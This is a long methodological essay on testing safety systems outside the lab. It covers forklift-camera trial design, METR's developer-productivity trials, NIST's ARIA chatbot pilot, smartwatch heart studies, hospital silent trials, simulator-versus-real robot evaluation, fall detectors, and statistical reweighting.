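If managers choose which drivers get the camera, they may pick the most careful ones, whose habits would make the camera look more effective than it is. Random assignment prevents this. Testers could randomise by shift, by driver or by warehouse. Switching the stop signal on and off by shift would give the most comparisons, but assigning it by driver is safer, because a driver who learned to rely on it on Monday would not be without it on Tuesday.

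Collisions are too rare to be the main measure, so the testers need something that happens many times a day and would change if drivers relied on the camera. The truck's speed as it approaches the end of an aisle is a good choice. The testers should name this main measure before the trial. They should also log whether the driver or the camera braked first, when the lens was covered, and which software version was running.

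The comparison group should drive ordinary trucks that carry the same camera with its stop signal disconnected, so that the same instrument measures both groups.

Assigning by driver requires enough drivers to detect a change in speed. Suppose drivers' average approach speeds have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, and the owner wants to detect an increase of 0.2. A simple comparison would need about 37 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But the owner already has each driver's usual speed from the three months of shadow operation, so the trial can compare how much each driver's speed changes. If those changes have a standard deviation of only 0.1, six drivers in each group are enough.

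A trial should run long enough for drivers' behavior to settle, because drivers who are unusually careful in the first week may have become careless by the tenth. The testers should plot approach speed each week. If it is still rising in the fourth week, ending the trial then would be too early to show where it settles. The testers should decide before the trial starts what would lead them to extend it.

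### What METR's trials teach about method

METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has run two unusually well-documented trials with people using their own tools. The trials measured productivity rather than safety, but a trial of a safety system would face many of the same problems.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none.

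METR measured how long developers took to finish tasks whose scope they had written down before the coin flip. Writing the scope down first was important because some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed contributions, which AI can increase by writing wordier code or splitting one job into several.

The researchers also used the forecasts to measure task difficulty. On average, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that group. After adjusting for the difference in difficulty, the researchers found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They also used screen recordings to check whether people had followed the rules, and found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

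The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Testers of a safety system should therefore be wary of questionnaires. A forklift driver may sincerely report that the camera hasn't changed how they drive, but the speed log is better evidence.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI tools today because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less room for AI to help.

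### Why the second trial gave an unreliable answer

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

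The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, although both intervals include no change. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

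Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial will find a saving of only about 8%, even if the remaining six are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Time was also harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has no obvious way to divide that time between them.

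In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The problem grew as the tools improved, making the same design less reliable within a year.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) used the published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. AI saved about 6% of the time overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour. When TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those that had gained most, the estimated saving rose to 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is an illustration and cannot correct the result, because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

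Cheaper substitutes for a trial have their own problems. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of seven staff members working with a coding agent and estimate how long each task would have taken without the agent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

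METR is considering several new designs, including shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to a condition with or without AI. All of these have drawbacks. For example, fixed tasks are less like a developer's real work, and assigning by developer may lead even more developers to refuse to take part.

When a company tests a monitor on its coding agent, developers may move awkward jobs to a computer without the monitor. The trial would then show few overridden warnings because the work most likely to trigger them was done elsewhere. The company should therefore count all the agent's work during the trial, including sessions run without the monitor. It should also record how often developers override a block and how long they take to do so, since overriding a long warning within half a second is good evidence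 that the developer didn't read it.

### Ordinary use with set tasks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a design somewhere between a laboratory test and a field trial in the pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), reports that the pilot tested seven AI applications from five organisations. Each was a chatbot built for one or more of three jobs: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals, or planning travel.

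These harmless jobs stood in for more serious risks. The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) used plot spoilers to represent dangerous information that a chatbot should withhold. Using spoilers lets ordinary people take part safely, but someone still has to show that a chatbot that withholds the end of a series would also withhold instructions for a weapon.

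NIST tested the applications in three ways. A tester sent fixed prompts, a second group tried to make the application break its rules, and a third group used it for an ordinary purpose. Annotators judged all 508 conversations, and the second and third groups also answered questionnaires. The table gives results for three of the applications, taken from NIST's pilot report (2025). Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean greater risk. The "rule-breaking" rows use only the annotators' answers on whether the application gave prohibited information or withheld permitted information.

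| Application and score | Scripted prompts | Adversarial testers | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planner, overall | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| Meal planner, rule-breaking | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |
| TV spoilers, overall | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| TV spoilers, rule-breaking | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Travel planner, overall | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Travel planner, rule-breaking | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |

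The meal planner looked worst under scripted prompts and best in ordinary use, while the TV application's overall scores showed the opposite pattern. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may have struggled with single automated prompts, or the script may not have resembled real use. The script had only eight prompts, most of them variations on hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, so a few bad answers could have a large effect.

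Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The overall risk scores combine different questions for each kind of test, and only ordinary users rated how complete and satisfying the answers were. Their dissatisfaction with the TV application raised its overall risk score. Ordinary use was the least risky of the application's three tests when only rule-breaking was counted. A buyer who saw only the overall scores could conclude that the application reveals more spoilers in normal use, when users may just have found it unhelpful.

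None of the scores has a margin of error, and NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task. In 741 cases, annotators considered whether an application had broken a rule. Before NIST calibrated their answers, they could not tell in 111 of those cases.

The ordinary-use test was only partly a field trial. NIST told participants to imagine they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, then gave them a chatbot to use. They could choose their own dietary needs and destinations, which made the conversations more varied than a script. But they didn't have to cook the meal. NIST used a questionnaire to ask how likely they were to make it, which is weaker evidence than finding out whether someone with a nut allergy followed a bad recipe. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning further evaluations of this kind.

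### Warnings on people's own watches

An irregular heartbeat warning on a smartwatch adds a safety function to a device its owner already wears. It checks for atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke and can come and go without symptoms.

The Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, recruited 419,297 Apple Watch owners through an app. When the software detected an irregular pulse, it notified the wearer, and the researchers mailed them an electrocardiogram patch to wear for up to a week. The patch provided independent ground truth because it records the heart's electrical activity, whereas the watch measures blood flow with light. The software notified 2,161 participants (0.52%), but only 450 returned a usable patch recording. Of those recordings, 34% showed atrial fibrillation.

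The other 66% of warnings were not necessarily false, because the irregular rhythm could have stopped before the patch arrived. The researchers therefore also looked at people whose watch gave another warning while they were wearing the patch. In 84% of these cases, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same time.

The study could not show how many people the watch had missed, because only people who were warned received a patch. A watch that detected one case in ten could have produced the same 84%.

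The Fitbit Heart Study, published in 2022, enrolled 455,699 people with their own Fitbit devices and notified about 1% of them of an irregular heart rhythm. Of the 1,057 notified people who returned a usable ECG patch recording, 340 had atrial fibrillation while wearing the patch. The Fitbit raised another alarm for 225 people during that time, and the patch confirmed 221 of these. The alarms were therefore rarely false, but about a third of the people with atrial fibrillation on the patch had no confirmed alarm while wearing it. The software checks only while the wearer is still and raises an alarm only for a sustained irregular rhythm, so it can miss short episodes.

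Even this figure covers only people the device had already warned once, and the device may do worse with everyone else. To find out, researchers would have to give patches to a random sample of people who had received no warning. If one in 200 of them had atrial fibrillation during the week, 1,000 patches would detect about five cases. Large trials seldom do this because it finds so few cases, but without such a sample researchers cannot estimate the miss rate for their users as a whole.

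In both studies, most people who received a warning dropped out before researchers could check it with a patch. Those who returned a patch may have been more worried or more organised than the rest. Neither study had a comparison group, so neither could show that the warnings prevented strokes.

### Shadow operation in hospitals

Hospitals also use shadow operation, which they call a silent trial. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. Developers freeze the system beforehand so that all the results come from the same version.

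In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) tested software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue for a radiologist. They ran it in seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester during June and July 2024. It analysed 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors, and no clinician saw the results.

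The software can report 124 findings, and the hospitals had to decide which should make an X-ray urgent. The live X-rays showed how much work each choice would create. To count misses, the researchers used an older group of 1,282 patients listed in the regional cancer registry as having lung cancer.

| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Live X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with the strongest link to cancer | 90.8% | 10.8% |
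| 32 chosen after review by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| All 41 that the team rated as high priority | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians' choice missed 53 of the 1,282 cancers. Moving from 18 findings to 32 caught 65 more cancers but doubled the number of X-rays in the urgent queue. With the longest list, more than a third of all X-rays were urgent, which would make the label much less useful to a radiologist. The shadow run was valuable mainly because it showed this trade-off before any patient's X-ray changed place in the queue.

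The miss rate of 4.1% needs more caution, because the researchers excluded cancers that were invisible on the X-ray and those for which the original report had described no abnormality. These exclusions suit a tool for reordering the queue, but they mean the figure doesn't cover cancers that the radiologists had overlooked. The clinicians also chose the 32 findings partly by how common they were in the same 1,282 patients, so the result may be slightly better than it would be in new patients. The authors include employees of the software's maker and of the company that supplied the platform.

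Nobody checked which of the 13,802 live patients had cancer. The researchers assumed that 1%, or 138, did, and applied the miss rate from the older group to estimate that the software would have missed about six. From this they calculated that 99.95% of patients without a flag did not have detectable lung cancer. That figure is high largely because the assumed prevalence is low, since even software that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

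Matching all the live patients to the cancer registry a year or two later would be a more efficient way to find those six patients than reading a random sample of the unflagged X-rays. There were about 10,800 unflagged X-rays, so a sample of 1,000 would have only a 44% chance of including any of the six. Matching would also replace the assumed 138 cancers with a real count. The range for the miss rate would still be wide, because six misses in 138 cancers would be consistent with anything from about 2% to 9%.

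Some systems are easier to test this way because the outcome becomes known for every case. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The software predicted how long each child would stay, and over six months the researchers compared its predictions for 1,052 admissions with the actual lengths of stay. This was a planning tool rather than a safety system, but its design is a good model for tests where every outcome becomes known within weeks.

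A silent run also tests whether the surrounding system gets cases to the model and produces results on time. Campanella and colleagues built software to run silent trials of a model that predicts a lung cancer mutation from microscope slides, and installed it at three institutions. The software can record whether the system found every eligible case, how often the analysis failed and how long each result took. An accurate prediction is useless if it arrives after the doctor has chosen a treatment. The trial's results should include these failures, because scoring only completed analyses would hide them.

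Clinicians do not see the AI's output during a silent run, so the run cannot show whether they would trust it or ignore it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run also cannot show how the tool would affect workload and reporting times. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* therefore distinguishes a silent run from a later study in which clinicians see the output and researchers measure what changes. There is still no standard method for silent runs. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance.

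### Finding what the forklift camera missed

The warehouse has no independent record, like a cancer registry, that would reveal the people the camera missed. If the camera misses someone who then jumps clear, its log will show an empty aisle. As in the hall, the ground truth has to come from a different kind of instrument. Laser scanners mounted at the aisle ends would suit the shadow period because they do not depend on the lighting. Someone can then review the video from every moment when a scanner detected movement in front of a truck.

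Suppose that over three months the camera signals for 24 real crossings and the scanners detect 23, 22 of them the same, making 25 crossings in all. The camera missed one of the 23 that the scanners detected, or about 4%, but with so few crossings its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 22%. The site record therefore can't replace the 400 crossings in the hall, although three or four misses out of 23 would be strong evidence that the crossings in the hall had been too easy to detect.

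The overlap also gives an estimate of how many crossings both instruments missed. If the instruments fail independently, the total number of crossings should be about 24 × 23 ÷ 22, or 25.1, so together they have probably found nearly all of them. The estimate will be too low if the same thing causes both to miss a crossing, as when a stack of pallets hides a person from both the camera and the scanner.

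Drivers and pickers can fill some of that gap by reporting near misses, as long as managers do not punish them for it. The trial team should collect these reports at the end of each shift, while people still remember which aisle they were in, and check each one against the camera's log. A report with no matching stop signal may be a miss that neither instrument recorded.

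## Carrying results from the test to real use

After three months of shadow operation, the forklift testers have about 25 real crossings, too few to compare miss rates with the 800 staged ones. But they can also compare how far away the camera first recognised each person. Suppose the average distance is 7.5 metres in the hall and 6 metres in the warehouse. If the distance typically varies by about 1.5 metres between crossings, 25 crossings give the warehouse average to within about 0.6 metres, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People are then easier to recognise in the hall, and the miss rate measured there is probably too low for the warehouse.

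A test can predict behavior in real use well or badly, however realistic it looks. For example, a high realism win rate doesn't show whether an agent that deletes the wrong files in 2% of simulated sessions will do so in 2% of real ones.

### Running the same systems in both settings

A direct way to check whether test results carry over to real use is to run the same systems in both, then compare how often they fail, which ones fail most and what they fail on. The camera's maker could do this by running five versions of its recognition software on one set of recordings from the test and one from real use. The same recordings work for every version because the software doesn't affect what the camera films before it signals a stop.

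A simulator can rank versions of a system correctly and still get their error rates wrong. Suppose three versions of the camera miss 1%, 2% and 4% of people on site, but 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% in a simulator. The Pearson correlation, r, between the two sets of rates is 1, because r measures only how closely they follow a straight line. A developer could use this simulator to pick the best version, but an owner who believed its miss rates would expect only a tenth of the real misses.

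Researchers therefore report several measures together. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses r alongside two measures of ranking. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which simulates a surgical robot, adds the mean bias error, which is the average of the simulated rate minus the real rate. For the three cameras, this error is −2.1 percentage points, which shows the problem.

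Even if a system fails equally often in the simulator and on site, the test can mislead, because the failures may differ. If the camera misses crouching people in the simulator and people in dark coats on site, the maker will spend its time fixing the wrong fault.

### Robot arms in simulators

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot workstations. They tested the same policies, the programs that turn a robot's camera pictures into arm movements, in SIMPLER and on real robots. They wanted just enough realism for the simulated results to follow the real ones. They adjusted the simulated arm until it moved like recordings of the real one, put photographs of the real background behind it, and copied the textures of real objects.

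For six policies on three kinds of task, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, the average correlation (r) was 0.924. Scoring a policy by how closely its movements match recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut, reached only 0.308.

Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation, that accounts for how much each error matters. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success rate from any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages those differences across all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 90%, 88% and 50% of the time. If a simulator swaps the top two, the result is (2 + 2 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 1.3 percentage points. If it swaps the bottom two, the result is (0 + 38 + 38) ÷ 3, or about 25 points, although an ordinary rank correlation would be 0.5 in both cases. SIMPLER's average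 was 5.6 points, and the shortcut's was 37.5.

Adding only some realistic details sometimes made the predictions worse. On the drawer tasks, the ranking error was 8.7 points with no visual matching. It rose to 14.2 when the researchers added the photographed background and the real drawer's texture but left the robot arm as it was, and fell to 5.0 when they matched all three. They suspect that inconsistent scenes disrupt the policies. The comparison covered only three policies, but it is a good reason not to judge a simulation by how realistic it looks, since most people would probably call the half-matched scene more realistic than the plain one.

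SIMPLER also predicted some kinds of failure. On real tables, unfamiliar patterned surfaces reduced success by 25% on average and plain ones by 4%. In simulation, the reductions were 24% and 2%. The simulation results also suggested that the policy Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the appearance of the robot's arm. When the researchers then wrapped a real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance did fall more than another policy's.

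The high correlations make the simulator look slightly better than it is. One of the six policies came from the beginning of training, and almost any simulator could distinguish it from a finished one. Developers more often have to choose between two similar versions. With only six policies, the correlations are also imprecise, and a measured r of 0.92 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.99.

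Several later projects use a world model, an AI model that generates the video a robot's cameras would record after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a policy in 80 matched scenes. The world model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. The correlation rose as the trials covered more environments and tasks. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), success rates predicted for 90 matched sessions differed from the real ones by an average of 2.41 percentage points.

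*SO-101 Bench* (2026) is more useful to a safety tester because it also compares individual runs. Its simulator was good at comparing policies, but every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Matched simulated and real runs had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time. In 57 of the 67 mismatches, the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into a bin in 9 of 9 simulated runs and 3 of 9 real ones. Real scores on bin tasks were low mainly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place.

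The Veo simulator underestimated real performance, the SO-101 simulator overestimated it, and OpenAI's replayed chats overestimated some behaviours and underestimated others. Testers therefore can't rely on a correction worked out for someone else's simulator and have to measure how far their own results differ from real use. Some have done very little of this. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a large simulated benchmark but compares its rankings with real robots on only one task, using three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and one failed in both, which is encouraging but very little evidence.

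### Staged falls and real falls

Fall detection shows what can happen when developers skip this check. A fall detector calls for help when its motion sensor registers a fall. Recording 100 real falls takes roughly 100,000 days of monitoring, so most developers have used staged falls, in which healthy volunteers drop onto mats.

In *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012), Bagalà, Becker and colleagues tested 13 published fall detectors on 29 real falls. On average, the detectors caught 57% of the falls. The one with the best balance of detections and false alarms had caught every staged fall in its developers' own test, but it caught 83% of the real falls and raised about five false alarms a day. In day-long recordings of three people, the 13 detectors raised between 3 and 85 false alarms each. Nearly all the falls came from patients with a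 rare brain disease that affects balance, so the exact figures may not hold for other older people.

The detectors failed partly because many were designed to detect a hard impact followed by a lying posture, but real fallers hit a wall, a bed or a desk on the way down, or landed on their knees. Another reason is that volunteers know they are about to fall. *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) describes "intent-to-fall" cues in staged falls, which also differ in body mechanics from the falls of frail older people.

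Two commercial products have done even worse. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) cites a device that detected about 94% of staged falls but 25% of real ones in a test with 18 people. Another device, a pendant, detected 19% of the falls that staff reported among 62 nursing-home residents.

A newer experiment separates the effect of staging falls from the difficulty of detecting them. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) trained six detectors on 465 staged falls by 14 volunteers, then tested them on 150 real falls by 54 people. The real falls came from a larger collection whose participants were about 76 years old on average. The F1 score in the table combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that were real falls, and a perfect score is 1.

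| Detector | Sensitivity, staged falls | Sensitivity, real falls | F1, staged | F1, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 99% | 37% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| MiniRocket | 99% | 36% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| QUANT | 94% | 48% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| WEASEL | 95% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| MrSQM | 97% | 67% | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| FallLM | 97% | 67% | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Mantis had the highest F1 on staged falls but missed almost two-thirds of the real ones. FallLM had the lowest F1 on staged falls and the highest in real use, so a buyer who relied on the staged scores would have rejected it first. (Its lead over QUANT on real falls is within the margin of error, and the researchers designed FallLM themselves.) When they trained the detectors on real falls instead, Mantis, QUANT, WEASEL and MiniRocket reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.83. The task was therefore feasible, and much of the loss in performance came from training on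 staged falls.

FallLM classifies each impact as low, medium or high by its measured acceleration. After training on staged falls, all its strongest signs of a fall included a high impact, but after training on real falls, they included medium impacts as well. This suggests that the volunteers who staged falls hit the ground harder than people do in real falls.

Training on real falls helps but does not solve the problem. Palmerini and colleagues trained and tested detectors on 143 real falls from 40 people. Their most promising detector had a sensitivity above 80%, with 0.56 false alarms an hour, or about seven in a 12-hour day. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a system with 92% sensitivity and 0.65 false alarms a day. Its developers also used real falls, but their data contained only 270 seconds of falling.

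More realistic staging may also help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector whose developers first studied how older people usually fall, then had volunteers imitate those circumstances. The detector went on to catch 8 of 10 real falls, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour. With only ten falls, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the result is only weak evidence, but the approach is sensible.

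Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* that detectors developed on staged falls perform poorly on real ones. According to *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, developers of most of the wearable systems it reviewed still validated them on healthy volunteers' staged falls. The forklift camera's maker would repeat the mistake if it set the recognition threshold using walkers who know that a truck is coming.

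### Correcting for the wrong mix of conditions

The staged falls were unlike real ones, and no calculation can correct for that. Results are easier to correct when the test events are realistic but occur in the wrong proportions.

Suppose the camera's maker sells to a chain of 100 warehouses, which together have 10,000 crossings a year. The maker runs a larger campaign with 1,000 staged crossings in each of three conditions.

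| Condition | Staged crossings | Misses | Miss rate | Share of real crossings | Contribution to real miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |
| Partly hidden | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 8% | 0.16% |
| Glare | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| All | 3,000 | 72 | 2.4% | 100% | 0.44% |

The raw miss rate of 2.4% comes from a test campaign in which a third of the crossings took place in glare. To estimate the rate in the warehouses, the testers multiply the miss rate in each condition by the share of warehouse crossings that occur in that condition, then add the results. This gives 0.44%, or 44 misses a year instead of 240, so the camera meets the 1% claim even though its raw miss rate was higher.

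The answer depends on the mix, which comes from site records and may be wrong:

| Clear view | Partly hidden | Glare | Miss rate | Misses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.44% | 44 |
| 82% | 16% | 2% | 0.58% | 58 |
| 86% | 8% | 6% | 0.63% | 63 |
| 78% | 8% | 14% | 1.02% | 102 |

Each percentage point that shifts from clear view to glare adds about five misses a year. At 14% glare, the camera no longer meets the claim, even though neither the camera nor the campaign has changed.

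The 25 crossings recorded at one warehouse are too few to establish the mix of conditions. If 2% of crossings happen in glare, there is a 60% chance that none of the 25 did. Three months of records from all 100 warehouses would contain about 50 crossings in glare, enough to estimate glare's share of crossings at between roughly 1.5% and 2.6%. But if those months were in summer, the records would provide little evidence about the low winter sun through the loading doors, however many crossings they contained.

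The miss rates are also uncertain, and the uncertainty in the clear-view rate matters most. Two misses in 1,000 independent clear-view crossings are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Because 90% of real crossings are in clear view, this range alone moves the overall rate between 0.28% and 0.91%. Testers who can fund another 1,000 crossings should therefore run most of them in clear view, even though it looks like the least interesting condition.

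Reweighting also assumes that glare in the hall is as difficult as glare in the warehouse. It can't account for a condition that nobody staged, such as steam from a cleaning machine. If steam occurs in 1% of crossings and the camera misses half the people in it, that adds 50 misses a year, more than all other misses combined.

### Adding simulated runs to real ones

The earlier plan for the camera kept simulated crossings out of the count because nobody had shown that the camera recognises simulated and real people equally well. Testers can still use simulation to make an estimate from real runs more precise, as long as they also simulate each of those runs.

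Suppose the camera first recognises people at an average of 6.8 metres in 100 real crossings. The testers recreate those crossings in the simulator, where the average is 7.6 metres. They then simulate another 1,900 crossings from the same mix of conditions and get 7.2 metres. The simulator is too optimistic, but its constant optimism cancels out when the two simulated averages are compared. The difference shows that the 100 real crossings happened to be easier than usual, so the testers should lower the real average. If they multiply the 0.4-metre difference by 0.76, the best factor when the real and simulated distances vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, the corrected average is 6.8 − 0.76 × 0.4, or about 6.5 metres.

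Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove how much this helps. With n real runs, N extra simulated ones and the best factor, the variance of the estimate is

variance from the real runs alone × (1 − r² × N ÷ (n + N))

With 100 real runs (n), 1,900 simulations (N) and r = 0.8, the multiplier is 1 − 0.64 × 0.95, or 0.392, so the estimate is as precise as one from 100 ÷ 0.392, or about 255, real runs. With r = 0.3, it is only as precise as one from about 109 real runs. Running more simulations wouldn't change much, since even an unlimited number would raise these figures to just 278 and 110.

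The r in this formula is the correlation between the real and simulated results of individual runs. SIMPLER's 0.924 is the correlation between policies' average real and simulated scores, so using it in the formula would overstate the benefit. *SO-101 Bench* found that a simulator can rank policies well while often getting single runs wrong.

Luo and colleagues at Nvidia and Harvard tried the method on recorded drives reconstructed in a simulator. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, r was 0.995, and 138 real runs gave the same precision as 807 would have without simulation. For a four-legged robot's ability to follow speed commands, r was 0.07, and the simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%. They then trained a model on some of the real runs to predict the real result from the simulated one. This raised r to about 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about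 6%, partly because the runs used for training could not count towards the estimate.

The formula assumes that the real and extra runs are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as real use. A campaign that deliberately includes more glare than real use breaks this assumption unless the testers reweight the results. The testers also have to estimate r and the correction factor from the paired runs. With 100 pairs, a measured r of 0.8 could reflect a true value between about 0.72 and 0.86, so the gain would be between 195 and 338 real runs.

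Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, warn that confidence intervals built this way can be too narrow when there are few real runs. Their own method gives wider intervals that remain valid for small samples. With 60 real trials of a robot arm and an r of 0.72, it reduced the number of real trials needed by just over a quarter, whereas the formula would have predicted nearly half. The reduction was about a fifth with an r of 0.59, and there was none when r was close to zero. The researchers also made the prediction steadier, with only extra simulation, by simulating 20 slightly different versions of each real starting position and averaging the results.

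Pooling works for averages, such as mean recognition distance, but helps little with rare misses. If the camera misses 1% of people, 100 real crossings will contain about one miss, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

### Concentrating the test on dangerous moments

Self-driving cars crash too rarely for ordinary sampling to estimate their crash rate well, even in simulation. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test, then reduces the weight of each crash by the same factor.

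The forklift campaign already does this crudely. Glare makes up 2% of real crossings and a third of the staged ones, so each miss in glare counts as 0.02 ÷ 0.333, or 0.06 of a miss. A miss with the person partly hidden counts as 0.24, and one in clear view as 2.7. The weighted total is 2 × 2.7 + 20 × 0.24 + 50 × 0.06, or 13.2 misses in 3,000 crossings, which is 0.44% again. The estimate is most sensitive to misses in clear view. One more would raise it to 0.53%, while one more miss in glare would hardly change it.

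*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applies the idea to whole stretches of traffic. The researchers used recorded driving to build a model that gives the probability of each manoeuvre by the cars around the tested one in ordinary traffic. In the accelerated test, these cars mostly follow that model, but at selected moments the one that poses the greatest danger may make a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability that the software has learned. For every step, the researchers divide the manoeuvre's probability in ordinary traffic by its probability in the test, then multiply these ratios to get the weight of the whole run.

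The software learned when to make hostile moves by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Most moments in traffic are uneventful, and the software learns nothing from them. The method is called "dense" in the title because the researchers removed these moments from the training data, discarding 99.3% of all time steps in one experiment.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million ordinary runs and once in 312 accelerated ones. After weighting, the accelerated runs matched the ordinary ones in crash rate, crash type and severity. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the researchers needed about 91,000 accelerated runs instead of 190 million ordinary ones. They also drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 runs. They calculated that they would have needed more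 than 20 million runs on each track in ordinary traffic.

These results are impressive, but the researchers compared them with their own model of ordinary traffic. They call the estimate unbiased because, on average, it equals what that model would give. If drivers on real roads cut in dangerously three times as often as in the model, the weights for those crashes will be three times too small. More runs would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Badithela and colleagues also object to importance sampling for self-driving cars because the real distribution of driving conditions is hard to model.

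Hazards missing from the model are a worse problem, because reweighting the results cannot add them. Feng and colleagues varied the surrounding vehicles and the road layout but left out weather, so their crash rates don't account for fog or ice. A crash predictor can also do well on aggregate measures and still miss truly rare, extreme cases, as *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns.

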